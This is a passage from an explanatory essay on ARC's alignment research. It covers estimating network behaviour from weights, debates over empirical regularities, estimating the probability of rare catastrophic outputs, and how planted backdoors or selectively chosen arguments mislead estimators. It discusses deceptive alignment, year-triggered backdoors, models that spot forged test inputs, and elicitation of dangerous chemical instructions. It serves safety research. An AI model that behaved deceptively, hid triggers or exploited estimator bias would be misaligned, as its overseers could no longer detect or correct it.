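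ARC has therefore posed an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, with a mean squared error no higher than sampling achieves with the same compute. A good method should also work on five more networks with the same architecture that ARC trained from different random seeds. Sampling is hard to beat because one run of the network takes only about 2,900 multiplications. An ordinary computer can do a thousand runs, or about three million multiplications, in a fraction of a second, and this gives the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points.

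Several people have tried to find explanations. One reader of ARC's post found a simple formula that closely predicts the activity of four neurons, given the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the set of active neurons follows a fairly stable pattern after a large number arrives, so one can treat the network as linear for given positions of the two largest numbers. ARC asked whether this could be used to estimate the network's accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed. That second reader followed up with more analysis but did not produce such an estimate.

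A commenter on *Returning to ARC* makes the much stronger claim of having computed the accuracy exactly from the weights. The evidence is a language model's summary of a private code repository, and nobody appears to have published an independent check. The reported figure, 0.953019, is also a reason for doubt because it supposedly matches a Monte Carlo estimate exactly. An independent Monte Carlo estimate would need more than 100 billion runs to be reliable to six decimal places, so both figures may come from the same set of sampled inputs. In that case, the method would be classifying errors already observed rather than predicting how many there are.

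Christiano had written in the same discussion that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone". In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk from 31 August, Hilton (2026) still said that the target of producing estimates as good as those from sampling can be surprisingly hard to reach, even for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters. No verified solution seems to have appeared as of October 2026.

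### Building the explanation during training

ARC regards its work on these three networks as a warm-up, because researchers did most of it by hand and ARC ultimately wants an algorithm that finds explanations. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* presents ARC's early case that this is feasible, and also identifies finding explanations as the most likely main technical risk in ARC's plan.

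The argument assumes that we have a formal definition of an explanation and a program that can check one. Finding explanations is then a search problem, much like training. Suppose an explanation never needs more parameters than the network it explains. If developers found networks by trying random weights, a random search for the explanation would take no longer. If they instead improved a network through small random changes, each change would require at most an equally large change to the explanation. ARC thought it plausible that the argument would extend to gradient descent.

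The assumption about size is false in general, as ARC showed with the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Its rules take perhaps 200 bits to state, but explaining some regularity in the grid might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC argued that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it arises often, so a search that uses as much compute as the simulation should find it. This argument depends on the simulation being large enough for the pattern to arise by chance, and ARC offered it as a reason to find the conjecture plausible, not as a proof.

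In 2025, ARC stated the idea more precisely as the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm T takes a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and produces the trained weights θ. ARC conjectures that every such T has an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed, produces the advice π, and runs for at most a constant factor longer than T. The estimator must match sampling on average over seeds, so it may do badly on a few unlucky training runs. If E takes as long as T, explaining the network doubles the total computing time. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100 percent and considers it small if it helps avoid a catastrophe.

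E can follow each change during training, which gives it an advantage over someone who receives only the finished network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a network with random weights, for which ARC already has methods that work when the network is wide and shallow. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the advice after each step of gradient descent so that the estimator stays accurate.

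ARC doesn't have that rule. Its current methods drop high-order cumulants, and the advice would have to identify which of these have become important through training. One suggestion is for the advice to describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The estimator could then treat the trained network much as it treats a random one. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. For instance, a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the structure that matters might then be in the scrambled result.

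ARC illustrates another difficulty with AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without any human games. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed specifies the network completely, but running it means repeating the whole of training, which an estimator with little time can't do. ARC tentatively suggests supplying a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. ARC admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

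In 2025 ARC listed trained two-layer networks among the cases where it was making progress. But when it announced its contest for random networks in 2026, it still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging, even when the networks are tiny. Another obstacle is practical. AI companies often continue training a model they already have, so E would have missed the start of its training. ARC might then have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch.

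### Empirical regularities

An AlgZoo network takes random numbers from a known distribution as input, so its accuracy is a mathematical fact that one could in principle deduce. Language models learn from text, and no formula exists for the distribution of text. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025), David Matolcsi identifies this difference as the main point on which ARC's project is likely to fail. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda.

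Matolcsi asks why GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full answer involves the 2008 election and everything that led to it, which nobody can deduce from the network's weights. But in the training data, "Obama" usually follows "Barack". Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and thinks an explanation should take them as given.

But if an explanation may take some facts as given, we need a way to decide which ones. For example, it might also be true throughout the training data that the model behaves well whenever a test requires it to. An explanation that took this as given would be useless for safety, because it would fit an honest model just as well as one that behaves well only to pass tests.

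As Matolcsi understood the plan in 2025, ARC wanted to give the search for explanations a limited compute budget and a score that rewarded explaining the most important things first, rather than set a fixed boundary between the two kinds of fact. He saw no way to define that score. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but knows no theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A search for such improvements could use up its budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model never learned, before it got to any deception in the model.

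An obvious remedy is to explain only what the model knows. Matolcsi doubted that this could be made precise, and thought it made no sense for a network that finds the second-largest number in a list. It is also unclear how it would apply to a model that uses outside tools. Such a model's success may depend on the Python interpreter working properly if it runs code, or on what is on the web and how people behave if it searches the web or asks people questions. An explanation limited to the model's beliefs would account for why the model expects to succeed, which isn't the same as why it succeeds.

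He raised a related problem with explanations that appeal to goals. We expect to find food in a shop, without knowing the details, because the staff are competent and it's their job to stock the shelves. An explanation of what an AI system does will often need similar reasoning when other people or AI systems are involved. But suppose the AI has to guard a diamond. An explanation based only on the AI's competence and its goal of having the cameras show the diamond would apply equally to an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi never learned how ARC would decide how much of an explanation could rely on goals.

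One defender of the plan replied with an analogy to training. Gradient descent memorises "Obama" but learns a general rule about falling fruit without explicit instructions, because it works by reducing the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. A suitable loss for explanations might guide such choices in the same way. Matolcsi objected that training only has to produce good predictions, whereas the search for explanations has to uncover scheming even when scheming doesn't affect the predictions, without spending its effort on everything else that doesn't affect them.

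A researcher from ARC first suggested working on formal explanations and leaving empirical regularities for later, but came to agree that no realistic application could avoid these regularities. One way around them might be to generate the inputs with a second network that turns random numbers into realistic text, which would make the input distribution mathematically exact. However, the second network has to learn from real text, so any explanation of it runs into the same problem.

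### Christiano's answer

In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, Christiano gave a bolder answer. He wrote that in 2025 ARC had been prepared to accept some logical facts as regularities without an explanation, such as the rule of thumb in chess that a queen is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because if the value of a queen needs no explanation, perhaps a model's honesty doesn't either. ARC now holds that everything in a purely computational system must have an explanation, including how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chance of beating a particular opponent. It counts only facts about data from an unknown source as empirical regularities.

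This seems to remove much of the ambiguity. An explanation has to derive which word GPT-2 produces after "Barack", because that follows from its weights, but it may take as given that "Obama" is usually the right word, because that is a fact about the text. Similarly, whether a model behaves well on fixed inputs is a matter of computation, so ARC can't excuse a failure to explain it by calling it a regularity.

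ARC would look for the simplest facts about the data from which the model's performance follows, such as "Obama follows Barack". This preference for simplicity is meant to exclude descriptions of the data that build in the good behaviour by claiming that the training inputs happen to be exactly those on which the model behaves well. Christiano argues that such a claim is about as complicated as the model itself, and that no reasonable learning method would prefer it. The preference has no effect when the data has no structure, for example when the task is to memorise a random function, but Christiano expects any model capable of serious misalignment to contain machinery for planning, memory and inference that a simpler account of the data doesn't include.

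He also thinks that finding explanations no longer requires choosing what is important. A single set of advice, with about as many parameters as the model, should capture everything the model has learned. The estimator would handle the remaining unstructured detail by using more compute, as it does for random networks. It is still necessary to choose which facts about the outside world to learn. ARC proposes to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, arguing that training couldn't have taught the model more than that. Facts about tools, such as that a calculator gives correct results, would be learned the same way.

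Christiano agreed that ARC can't guarantee that an AI built by another AI will be safe. He sees this as a separate alignment problem, which the AI doing the building would face just as human researchers do now.

ARC accepts that it can learn facts about the data only by looking at examples. For instance, it writes in its 2026 essay that deduction cannot reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. ARC considers sampling acceptable here because the world has not been optimised to look good to us, whereas gradient descent has optimised the model's parameters to do so, possibly to the point of deceiving us. This argument is less reassuring when the inputs come from other AI systems or from people trying to manipulate the model.

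Combining the two kinds of knowledge can also improve accuracy. Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, and we want to know how often a function f returns 1. We could run f on T sampled inputs and average the results. Or we could use the same inputs to estimate the mean, then deduce the average of f from that estimate. If f returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 for others, and the true mean is 0, the first method has a mean squared error of 0.25/T and the second about 0.16/T. The second method does better because it uses the shape of the distribution, which we assumed we knew. For text, we would have to learn that shape too, and ARC has spent very little time on the concrete problems this raises.

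The new position is clearer than the old one but hasn't been tested. Christiano says ARC could test it fairly quickly once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi replied only that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage. Matolcsi's 2025 post offers a reasonable first standard. He would be impressed if ARC explained networks trained on one simple task, such as finding the second-largest number, but would become hopeful about realistic models only if a single method worked across several different tasks.

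### The odds, according to Christiano

When Christiano came back to lead ARC in the summer of 2026, he divided its programme into two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon.

Christiano's evidence for the second bet comes from the history of mathematics, in which people have discovered thousands of surprising phenomena by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, and he hopes it can find their explanations too. The analogy has a weakness, since mathematicians mostly choose phenomena they have some hope of understanding, while training selects weights only for performance. A commenter thought the plan sounded like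 a bet on P = NP, the claim that any solution that is quick to check is also quick to find. He answered that the two are unrelated. The bet concerns only explanations for networks that some training process has found, not solutions to arbitrary problems.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. These goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to extend the method to real-world data, and to answer questions about a model's behaviour that sampling can't answer. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. Matolcsi had put the ambitious plan's chance of success at roughly zero, and reported that his former colleagues usually said 10 to 20 percent.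 All these estimates are personal judgements without supporting calculations, and the people making them disagree about how far the existing results will extend.

Christiano also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, which would mean by the summer of 2027. He says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does.

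## Could heuristic arguments bound rare behaviour?

The last of Christiano's ambitious goals is to answer questions about a model that sampling can't answer. For safety, the most important of these is how likely a model is to do something catastrophic that nobody has yet seen it do. ARC calls this problem low probability estimation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines it as estimating the probability that a model's output has some yes-or-no property on inputs drawn from a formally specified distribution, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

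With M for the model and C for a detector that returns 1 when an output is catastrophic, the goal is to estimate

p = P[C(M(x)) = 1]

for a random input x from the distribution. If a tester can afford N runs, the hard cases are those in which p is far below 1/N. After a billion runs without a catastrophe, the tester can't tell whether p is one in ten billion or one in a trillion trillion.

Such small probabilities matter because a change in the inputs can make a rare event common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032. The model behaves exactly as its developers want unless the check succeeds, in which case it does something completely different. The check almost never succeeds on today's inputs, but it would succeed nearly every time in 2032.

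### Training against an estimate

A developer who suspected such a switch could try to trigger it with documents that appear to come from 2032. In adversarial training, someone finds an input that causes bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model not to respond that way. But a forged newspaper might name an implausible president, and a capable model could use that mistake to distinguish the test from real use.

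Hilton proposes searching for a distribution instead of a single input. The developer leaves the doubtful details blank and fills them in at random. If ten details must all look right, and each has a 1 in 100 chance, only one document in 10²⁰ triggers the bad behaviour, so sampling would almost certainly miss it. An estimator that analyses the weights might find that a different neuron responds to each detail, and that the bad behaviour follows when all ten are active. The developer could then train the model to lower the estimated probability, or choose a different model.

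Ordinary training can't teach a model to avoid an event that never appears in a sample, because such an event has no effect on the weights. ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* argues that training against a deductive estimate could produce a model that reliably avoids a dangerous event it has never encountered. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents the approach as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave.

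The developer still needs a distribution that gives the trigger some chance of appearing. This is difficult if the trigger is cryptographic, such as any input whose hash begins with 100 zeros. Hashes are quick to compute but hard to reverse, so nobody could find such an input on purpose, and the chance that a random input qualifies is about 10⁻³⁰. Even a perfect estimate would then be too small to influence training much. Hilton suggests defining the distribution indirectly, as all inputs whose hash begins with that many zeros. An estimator might be able to reason about these inputs without producing one, but it would have to be much more capable than anything ARC has built.

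The estimate would also have to cover more than one pass through a network. A listener pointed out that real threats involve long interactions, and Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle a model that writes many tokens (words or pieces of words), runs Python code and reads the results. He called this "scarily ambitious".

### Three conditions, each met once in a million

In ARC's earlier example of three independent conditions, a tester could estimate the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁸ after about three million runs by multiplying the conditions' observed frequencies, but the estimate would be rough. Even if the tester checks for all three conditions in every run, each should turn up only about three times. Each condition has a 5 percent chance of never turning up, so there is about a one in seven chance that at least one is missing and the estimate is 0. With 100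 million runs, each condition should turn up about 100 times, and the estimate would typically be off by about 17 percent. The tester would need ten billion times as many runs to expect one catastrophe.

However, these runs provide very little evidence about whether the conditions are independent. Suppose that when one condition holds, each of the others holds one time in a thousand, and that when two hold, the third also holds one time in a thousand. The true probability that all three hold is then 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. But any given pair of conditions holds together only once in a billion runs, so 100 million runs would probably include none in which even two conditions hold.

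The case for independence therefore has to come from elsewhere. An analysis of the weights can show whether the model computes the three conditions from shared parts. But the conditions might also occur together in the data, for instance because one kind of user tends to meet all three, and such a pattern can't be deduced from the weights.

### A test on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used eight simple input distributions, in which the token at each position is independent of the others. The rare event, standing in for a catastrophe, was the model giving its highest score to one particular token, such as "tree". They chose tokens for which the probability of this event was between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

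They measured the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each method could use only as much computation as 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. With that budget, plain sampling would usually miss even the most common of these events. The measured probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events, because a one-in-a-billion event should occur only about four times in 2³² runs.

Two of the methods used importance sampling. Suppose the target token gets the highest score only when a certain word appears at one position, which happens in one input in 50,000. A tester can put that word in half of the inputs and give each success a weight of 1/25,000 to compensate. The average is still 1/50,000, but a hundred runs are enough for a decent estimate.

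The tester has to find which inputs to favour. Both methods do this with gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the target token's score. The first method adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. The second moves from one input to another by replacing tokens, favouring replacements that make the target more likely. Either method can go wrong by concentrating on too few of the inputs that cause the event, because an estimator has to cover all the different kinds of such input, not just find one as an adversary would.

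The other two methods use activation extrapolation. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, record the values near its output, and extrapolate to values that didn't occur. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. If the target is behind by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, it catches up only when the gap is five standard deviations from its average, which has a probability of about one in 3.5 million in a normal distribution. But Wu and Hilton found that a normal distribution that matched typical scores didn't describe the extreme ones well.

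The better extrapolation method splits the values in the last hidden layer into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sampled inputs, one along a single direction and the other containing the rest. It then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run. With 65,536 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting algorithm avoids checking them one by one. The method applies the presumption of independence by treating the two uncorrelated parts as if they were fully independent.

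Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 0 when the estimate is right. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. This asymmetry suits a safety problem, where underestimates are more dangerous.

The two importance sampling methods did best. The extrapolation method that recombined parts came next, and did considerably better than naive sampling, which for events this rare amounts to guessing a constant. The simple normal fit did much worse. Results varied widely between input distributions. ARC accepts that its own approach did worse than methods that search for bad inputs, but maintains that searching fails in some theoretical cases, such as the hash.

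This was a limited test of ARC's idea, because the extrapolation methods modelled only the end of the network and estimated its usual behaviour from samples. They didn't include any analysis of how the earlier layers produce the rare output. Even so, the result supports searching for bad inputs when gradients can guide the search, though it provides little evidence about triggers that someone has made hard to find.

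Wu and Hilton also explain how lowering a probability estimate generalises adversarial training. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, lowering it means training on the bad inputs the search found, weighted by how likely they are. This is impossible when the search finds no bad inputs. An extrapolated estimate can still be above zero in that case, and its gradient can be used to change the model's weights to reduce it.

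### Rare outputs of random networks

By 2026, ARC had gone back to simpler networks and tried a more fully deductive method. For the rare-event experiment in its paper on wide random MLPs, ARC used networks with 4 hidden layers of width 256. It replaced the last activation function with a threshold that returns 1 when a neuron's input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The neuron's average output is then the probability that its input exceeds 3.

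ARC estimated these probabilities with cumulant propagation, tracking cumulants up to order 3, and compared the results with sampling that used similar compute, enough for 5,695 runs. It used 205 random seeds and grouped the results by true probability into seven ranges, each spanning a factor of ten. It measured error relative to the size of the probabilities in each range.

When p is small, estimating it from N sampled runs gives a typical relative error of about 1/√(Np). If p is 1/N, the error is 100 percent, the same as always guessing 0. If p is 100 times lower, or about one in 570,000 for N = 5,695, the error is 1,000 percent. Most samples of that size then contain no events and give an estimate of 0, but an occasional sample contains one and gives an estimate 100 times too high.

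At that probability, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30 percent. Sampling would need about 6.3 million runs for the same accuracy, around 1,100 times as many as it had. Cumulant propagation kept its advantage down to probabilities of about one in 57 million, nearly 10,000 times lower than 1/N. Below that, none of the methods did significantly better than guessing 0.

ARC also tested two combinations of sampling and extrapolation. One used samples to measure the mean and variance of each neuron's input, then assumed a normal distribution. The other also measured the third cumulant, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. For probabilities below 1/N, the second did better than the first, and full cumulant propagation did better than both. Replacing the sampled mean and variance with propagated ones made little difference to the first method, because most of its error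 came from ignoring the higher cumulants. In these networks, deducing the third cumulant was therefore more accurate than estimating it from samples.

These rare events were the extreme values of a neuron whose input has a nearly normal distribution, and you can infer a lot about the extremes of such a distribution from its middle. A trained model that switches to catastrophic behaviour when the year is 2032 may be quite different, since there needn't be a gradual transition between its ordinary and catastrophic behaviour.

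### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Samples can also support forecasts of failures that haven't happened yet, without analysing the weights. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask what an evaluation with a thousand queries implies about a deployment with a hundred thousand. A language model's replies are partly random, so a query the model nearly always refuses can still have a small probability of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability.

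Calculating the probability that a model produces one exact sentence in response to a query takes little compute, because it is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. An evaluation therefore provides this probability for every query, even if it finds no failures. The next step is to forecast how high the probability will be for the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

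The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) ≈ A/nᶜ,

where A and c are positive constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation.

Suppose that Q(100) is e⁻¹⁶, about one in nine million, and Q(1,000) is e⁻¹², about one in 160,000. This tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 16 to 12. The formula implies that each further tenfold increase will also shrink it by a quarter, to 9 at n = 10,000 and 6.75 at n = 100,000. The most dangerous query in 100,000 would have an elicitation probability of about e⁻⁶·⁷⁵, or one in 850.

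Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main set of forecasts of this kind, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, and 72 percent were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

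Most of these tests concerned the probability of one specific sentence, but a model can give the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled many replies to each query and checked them for a revealing keyword. They correctly predicted in 75 percent of cases whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts worked on production language models, which ARC's deductive methods can't yet handle. But the forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the evaluation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. They haven't checked this because it would require generating that many queries. They also assumed that the evaluation and the deployment draw queries from the same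 distribution, but real adversaries adapt to the model.

The method also requires ordinary queries to show some trace of the behaviour. A model that switches behaviour in 2032 might show none before then. The ten highest probabilities would then come from unrelated accidents, and a line through them would not predict the switch. Deduction from the weights has an advantage in principle, because the switch must be in the weights even when it affects no sampled output.

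### An estimate is not a bound

An estimate gives a bound only if it comes with a guarantee about the size of its error. Without that guarantee, an estimate of one in a billion doesn't rule out a higher true probability.

ARC has proved a guarantee of this kind for cumulant propagation in wide random networks. Ignoring constant factors, the squared error averaged over random draws of the weights is at most ε². By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity can be at least 100 times its average no more than 1 percent of the time. So for at least 99 percent of random networks, the squared error is below 100ε² and the error is below 10ε.

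Certifying in this way that a catastrophe has a probability of at most one in a million requires ε to be at most 10⁻⁷, because the margin of 10ε can't exceed 10⁻⁶ even if the estimate is 0. Markov's inequality makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed. If they were normally distributed around zero, a margin of 2.6ε would cover 99 percent of networks, and ε could be about four times larger.

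An accuracy of 10⁻⁷ takes a lot of computation, because it requires a mean squared error of 10⁻¹⁴. The error falls roughly as 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width and K is the highest order of cumulant used, so a network of width 256 would need K = 6. ARC's experiments stopped at K = 4. The number of operations in ARC's faster version grows as nᴷ, which for K = 6 equals about four billion runs of the network, before counting constant factors. By comparison, the reasoning behind the 3/N rule implies that about 4.6 million runs without a failure are enough to show, with 99 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. Wider networks need a lower K, so deduction compares better with sampling as width increases.

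This calculation somewhat understates how well cumulant propagation can do, because its errors can be much smaller when the event is rare. In ARC's experiment, an error of under 30 percent for a probability of one in 570,000 corresponds to an ε of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, using K = 3 and only as much computation as 5,695 runs. But ARC grouped its results by true probability, which a user doesn't know. A user who gets an estimate of one in 570,000 needs to know how often an event with a much higher true probability gets such a low estimate. The proof also doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because it applies to polynomial activation functions and a threshold isn't polynomial. ARC's researchers believe they could extend it with more work.

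The 99 percent also means something different from the confidence level in sampling. Sampling uses fresh random inputs, so its guarantee holds for any network, however it was made. In ARC's theorem, the randomness is in the weights. The theorem implies that few random networks have large errors, but it implies nothing about a network whose weights were trained or chosen by a person. A compact proof avoids this problem because it applies to a particular network, though its bound may be too loose to be useful.

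Selection weakens the guarantee even if every candidate is a random network. Suppose a developer draws many networks and keeps only the one in 10,000 with the lowest estimates. The average squared error among these could be up to 10,000 times higher than among all the networks, because these might be exactly the networks whose risk the estimator understates. The typical error could then be 100ε instead of ε.

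Training a network to lower its estimated risk is a much stronger form of selection. ARC's experiment with training a student network points to a related difficulty. When a developer estimates the loss by sampling, the errors differ from step to step and partly cancel out. ARC's deductive estimate has no random error, but it has a bias that can persist across steps. In a safety application, training might find weights that exploit this bias, lowering the estimate without lowering the true probability.

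### What a safety case could use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A high estimate of the probability of catastrophic behaviour could be useful to its writers even without a guarantee that the estimate is accurate. If an estimator attributed the risk to three neurons being active together, developers could activate those neurons and see what the model does. If the model misbehaved, they would have evidence that didn't depend on trusting the estimator.

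A low estimate is harder to rely on. Developers would need evidence that the estimator is accurate for networks trained like theirs. They could train many such networks and compare the estimates with sampled frequencies for events common enough to count, much as Wu and Hilton did for their rare tokens. If the estimates were accurate for probabilities down to one in a million, that would be some reason to trust them at one in a trillion, but trusting them there would be an extrapolation, like the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

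They would also have to control how they found the explanation behind the estimate, because the search might systematically bias the estimate. ARC lists this as an open problem called cherry-picking. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to stop searching once the estimate is low enough. Any estimate that the developer used in training would need a separate check, because the model might have adapted to the estimate's errors.

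A safety case has to include the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose the three conditions in ARC's example appear to be independent, but there is a 1 percent chance that a hidden cause always produces them together. The overall probability of a catastrophe is then about 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸, which is ten billion times higher than the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ that assumes independence. Measuring the three conditions more precisely would hardly change this figure. Developers would need stronger evidence that no such cause exists to lower it.

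## How planted correlations defeat the presumption of independence

Someone with access to a model's weights can plant a hidden cause, and ordinary training might produce one too. Such a cause can be almost invisible in the separate probabilities that an estimate multiplies together.

In the earlier example, three conditions each hold once in a million runs, and a catastrophe occurs when all three hold together. A backdoor could make all three hold whenever a trigger appears, in one input in a billion. The probability of each condition would rise only from 1 in a million to 1.001 in a million, and multiplying the three would give 1.003 × 10⁻¹⁸, almost the same estimate as before. The true probability of catastrophe would be about 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate.

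Measuring the conditions more precisely is a poor way to find the trigger. In a trillion runs, each condition should hold about a million times, with a typical error of a thousand, which is as large as the rise being measured. But the trigger should also appear about a thousand times in those runs, so a tester would see the catastrophe long before detecting the change in any one condition.

Tracking correlations between pairs of conditions doesn't help much either. The correlation coefficient between any two is only about 0.001, and their covariance is about 10⁻⁹. Suppose an estimator had all three covariances and applied the usual correction, adding each covariance times the probability of the remaining condition. Its estimate would rise to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, still more than 300,000 times too low. To get the right answer, the estimator needs an argument that identifies the trigger.

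If the inputs have 100 bits and the three conditions hold independently, about 10¹² of the 10³⁰ possible inputs meet all three, give or take about a million. The trigger adds another 10²¹ such inputs, an excess that chance would not produce. By the no-coincidence principle, this excess must have a reason. Here the reason is that an attacker chose the weights to create it, and the attacker has a motive to keep that reason secret.

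Training could create a similar link without anyone intending it. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one, with the training process as the attacker. A single internal check, such as the one for the year 2032 in Hilton's example, could control many parts of a model. Those parts might look unrelated on every training input but all change together when the check succeeds.

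### True arguments, chosen to mislead

An estimate can also go wrong when nobody has tampered with the model, because whoever supplies the estimator's arguments can choose which ones to include. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2022 that how good a heuristic argument is can depend on who found it, which isn't true of a valid proof.

Suppose a sum has 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no visible pattern. The estimate of the total starts at 0, and the true total is typically within a hundred or so of that. Someone computes every term but reports only the 5,000 or so that equal +1. Each reported value is correct and gives no reason to revise the default estimate of 0 for any other term, so the estimate of the total rises to about 5,000. It moves back toward the true total only as someone supplies the missing terms.

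If the terms of an infinite sum shrink at the right rate, the whole sum is finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative ones to minus infinity. The estimate then may never settle, because however many terms the estimator already has, someone choosing which terms to add next can push it as far as they like in either direction.

The estimate can still be wrong when both sides present arguments. Suppose a sum has 9,000 terms, of which a third are +2 and the rest are −1, so the total is 0. Two debaters take turns, one presenting the +2s and the other the −1s. Each pair of turns raises the estimate by 1, so after 3,000 turns each it stands at 3,000. Both debaters are equally honest and present the same number of terms, but one side's terms are larger. Because the sum is finite, the other debater can eventually correct the estimate by presenting the remaining terms.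 Christiano and colleagues give an infinite version in which the true sum is finite but the estimate grows forever. They also describe a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, but an arguer can keep moving its estimate back and forth between values near the two ends of that range.

Leaving out one fact can even make an estimate impossible. Let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose the arguments establish that X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z. Nobody mentions X and Z, so cumulant propagation takes their covariance to be 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

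6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. Two variables that both follow Y this closely must also follow each other, with a covariance of at least 0.62. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. For pairs of variables, a program can find such defaults in a reasonable time. For relations among more variables, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoided an exponential amount of computation. They also believed that every fully precise estimator then in existence would accept spurious arguments for false conclusions.

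Correcting for selection requires knowing how the arguments were chosen. If someone searched for the argument that would raise an estimate the most, their failure to find a stronger one is evidence. But a heuristic estimator receives only the arguments, not information about the search. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem was probably limited to badly behaved quantities like these sums. They wrote that it would call the whole project into question if it affected arbitrary quantities.

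ARC's later plan for a single set of advice about the whole model leaves less room for selection, because nobody picks the advice to answer a particular question. But ARC acknowledges in a comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that a very specific question, one that takes n bits to state, may need another n bits of advice. A program that detects one kind of catastrophe could be such a question. A developer who wanted a low estimate could then still choose extra advice that lowers it.

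### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study planted behaviour as a game. Its rules are:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f that answers each input with 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from this distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*. It must disagree with f on the trigger but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall. Both functions must come from a class fixed in advance, such as circuits up to a certain size.
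4. A coin flip decides whether the defender gets f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender sees the function's full description, can draw more random inputs, and must decide whether to accept the given input or reject it as a trigger.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. They judge one input at a time, as a monitor would while a model is running. Judging a model before it runs would be harder, because an attacker can in theory plant backdoors that no feasible inspection of the model alone can detect.

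The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, they could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender could do no better than guess. The attacker must also choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, they could put odd behaviour into f at that input, then remove it to produce f*.

The random choice of trigger is also where the game differs most from deceptive alignment. A deceptive model would respond to whatever it treated as a sign that it was no longer in training, and that sign would not have been chosen at random.

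### Defence by relearning

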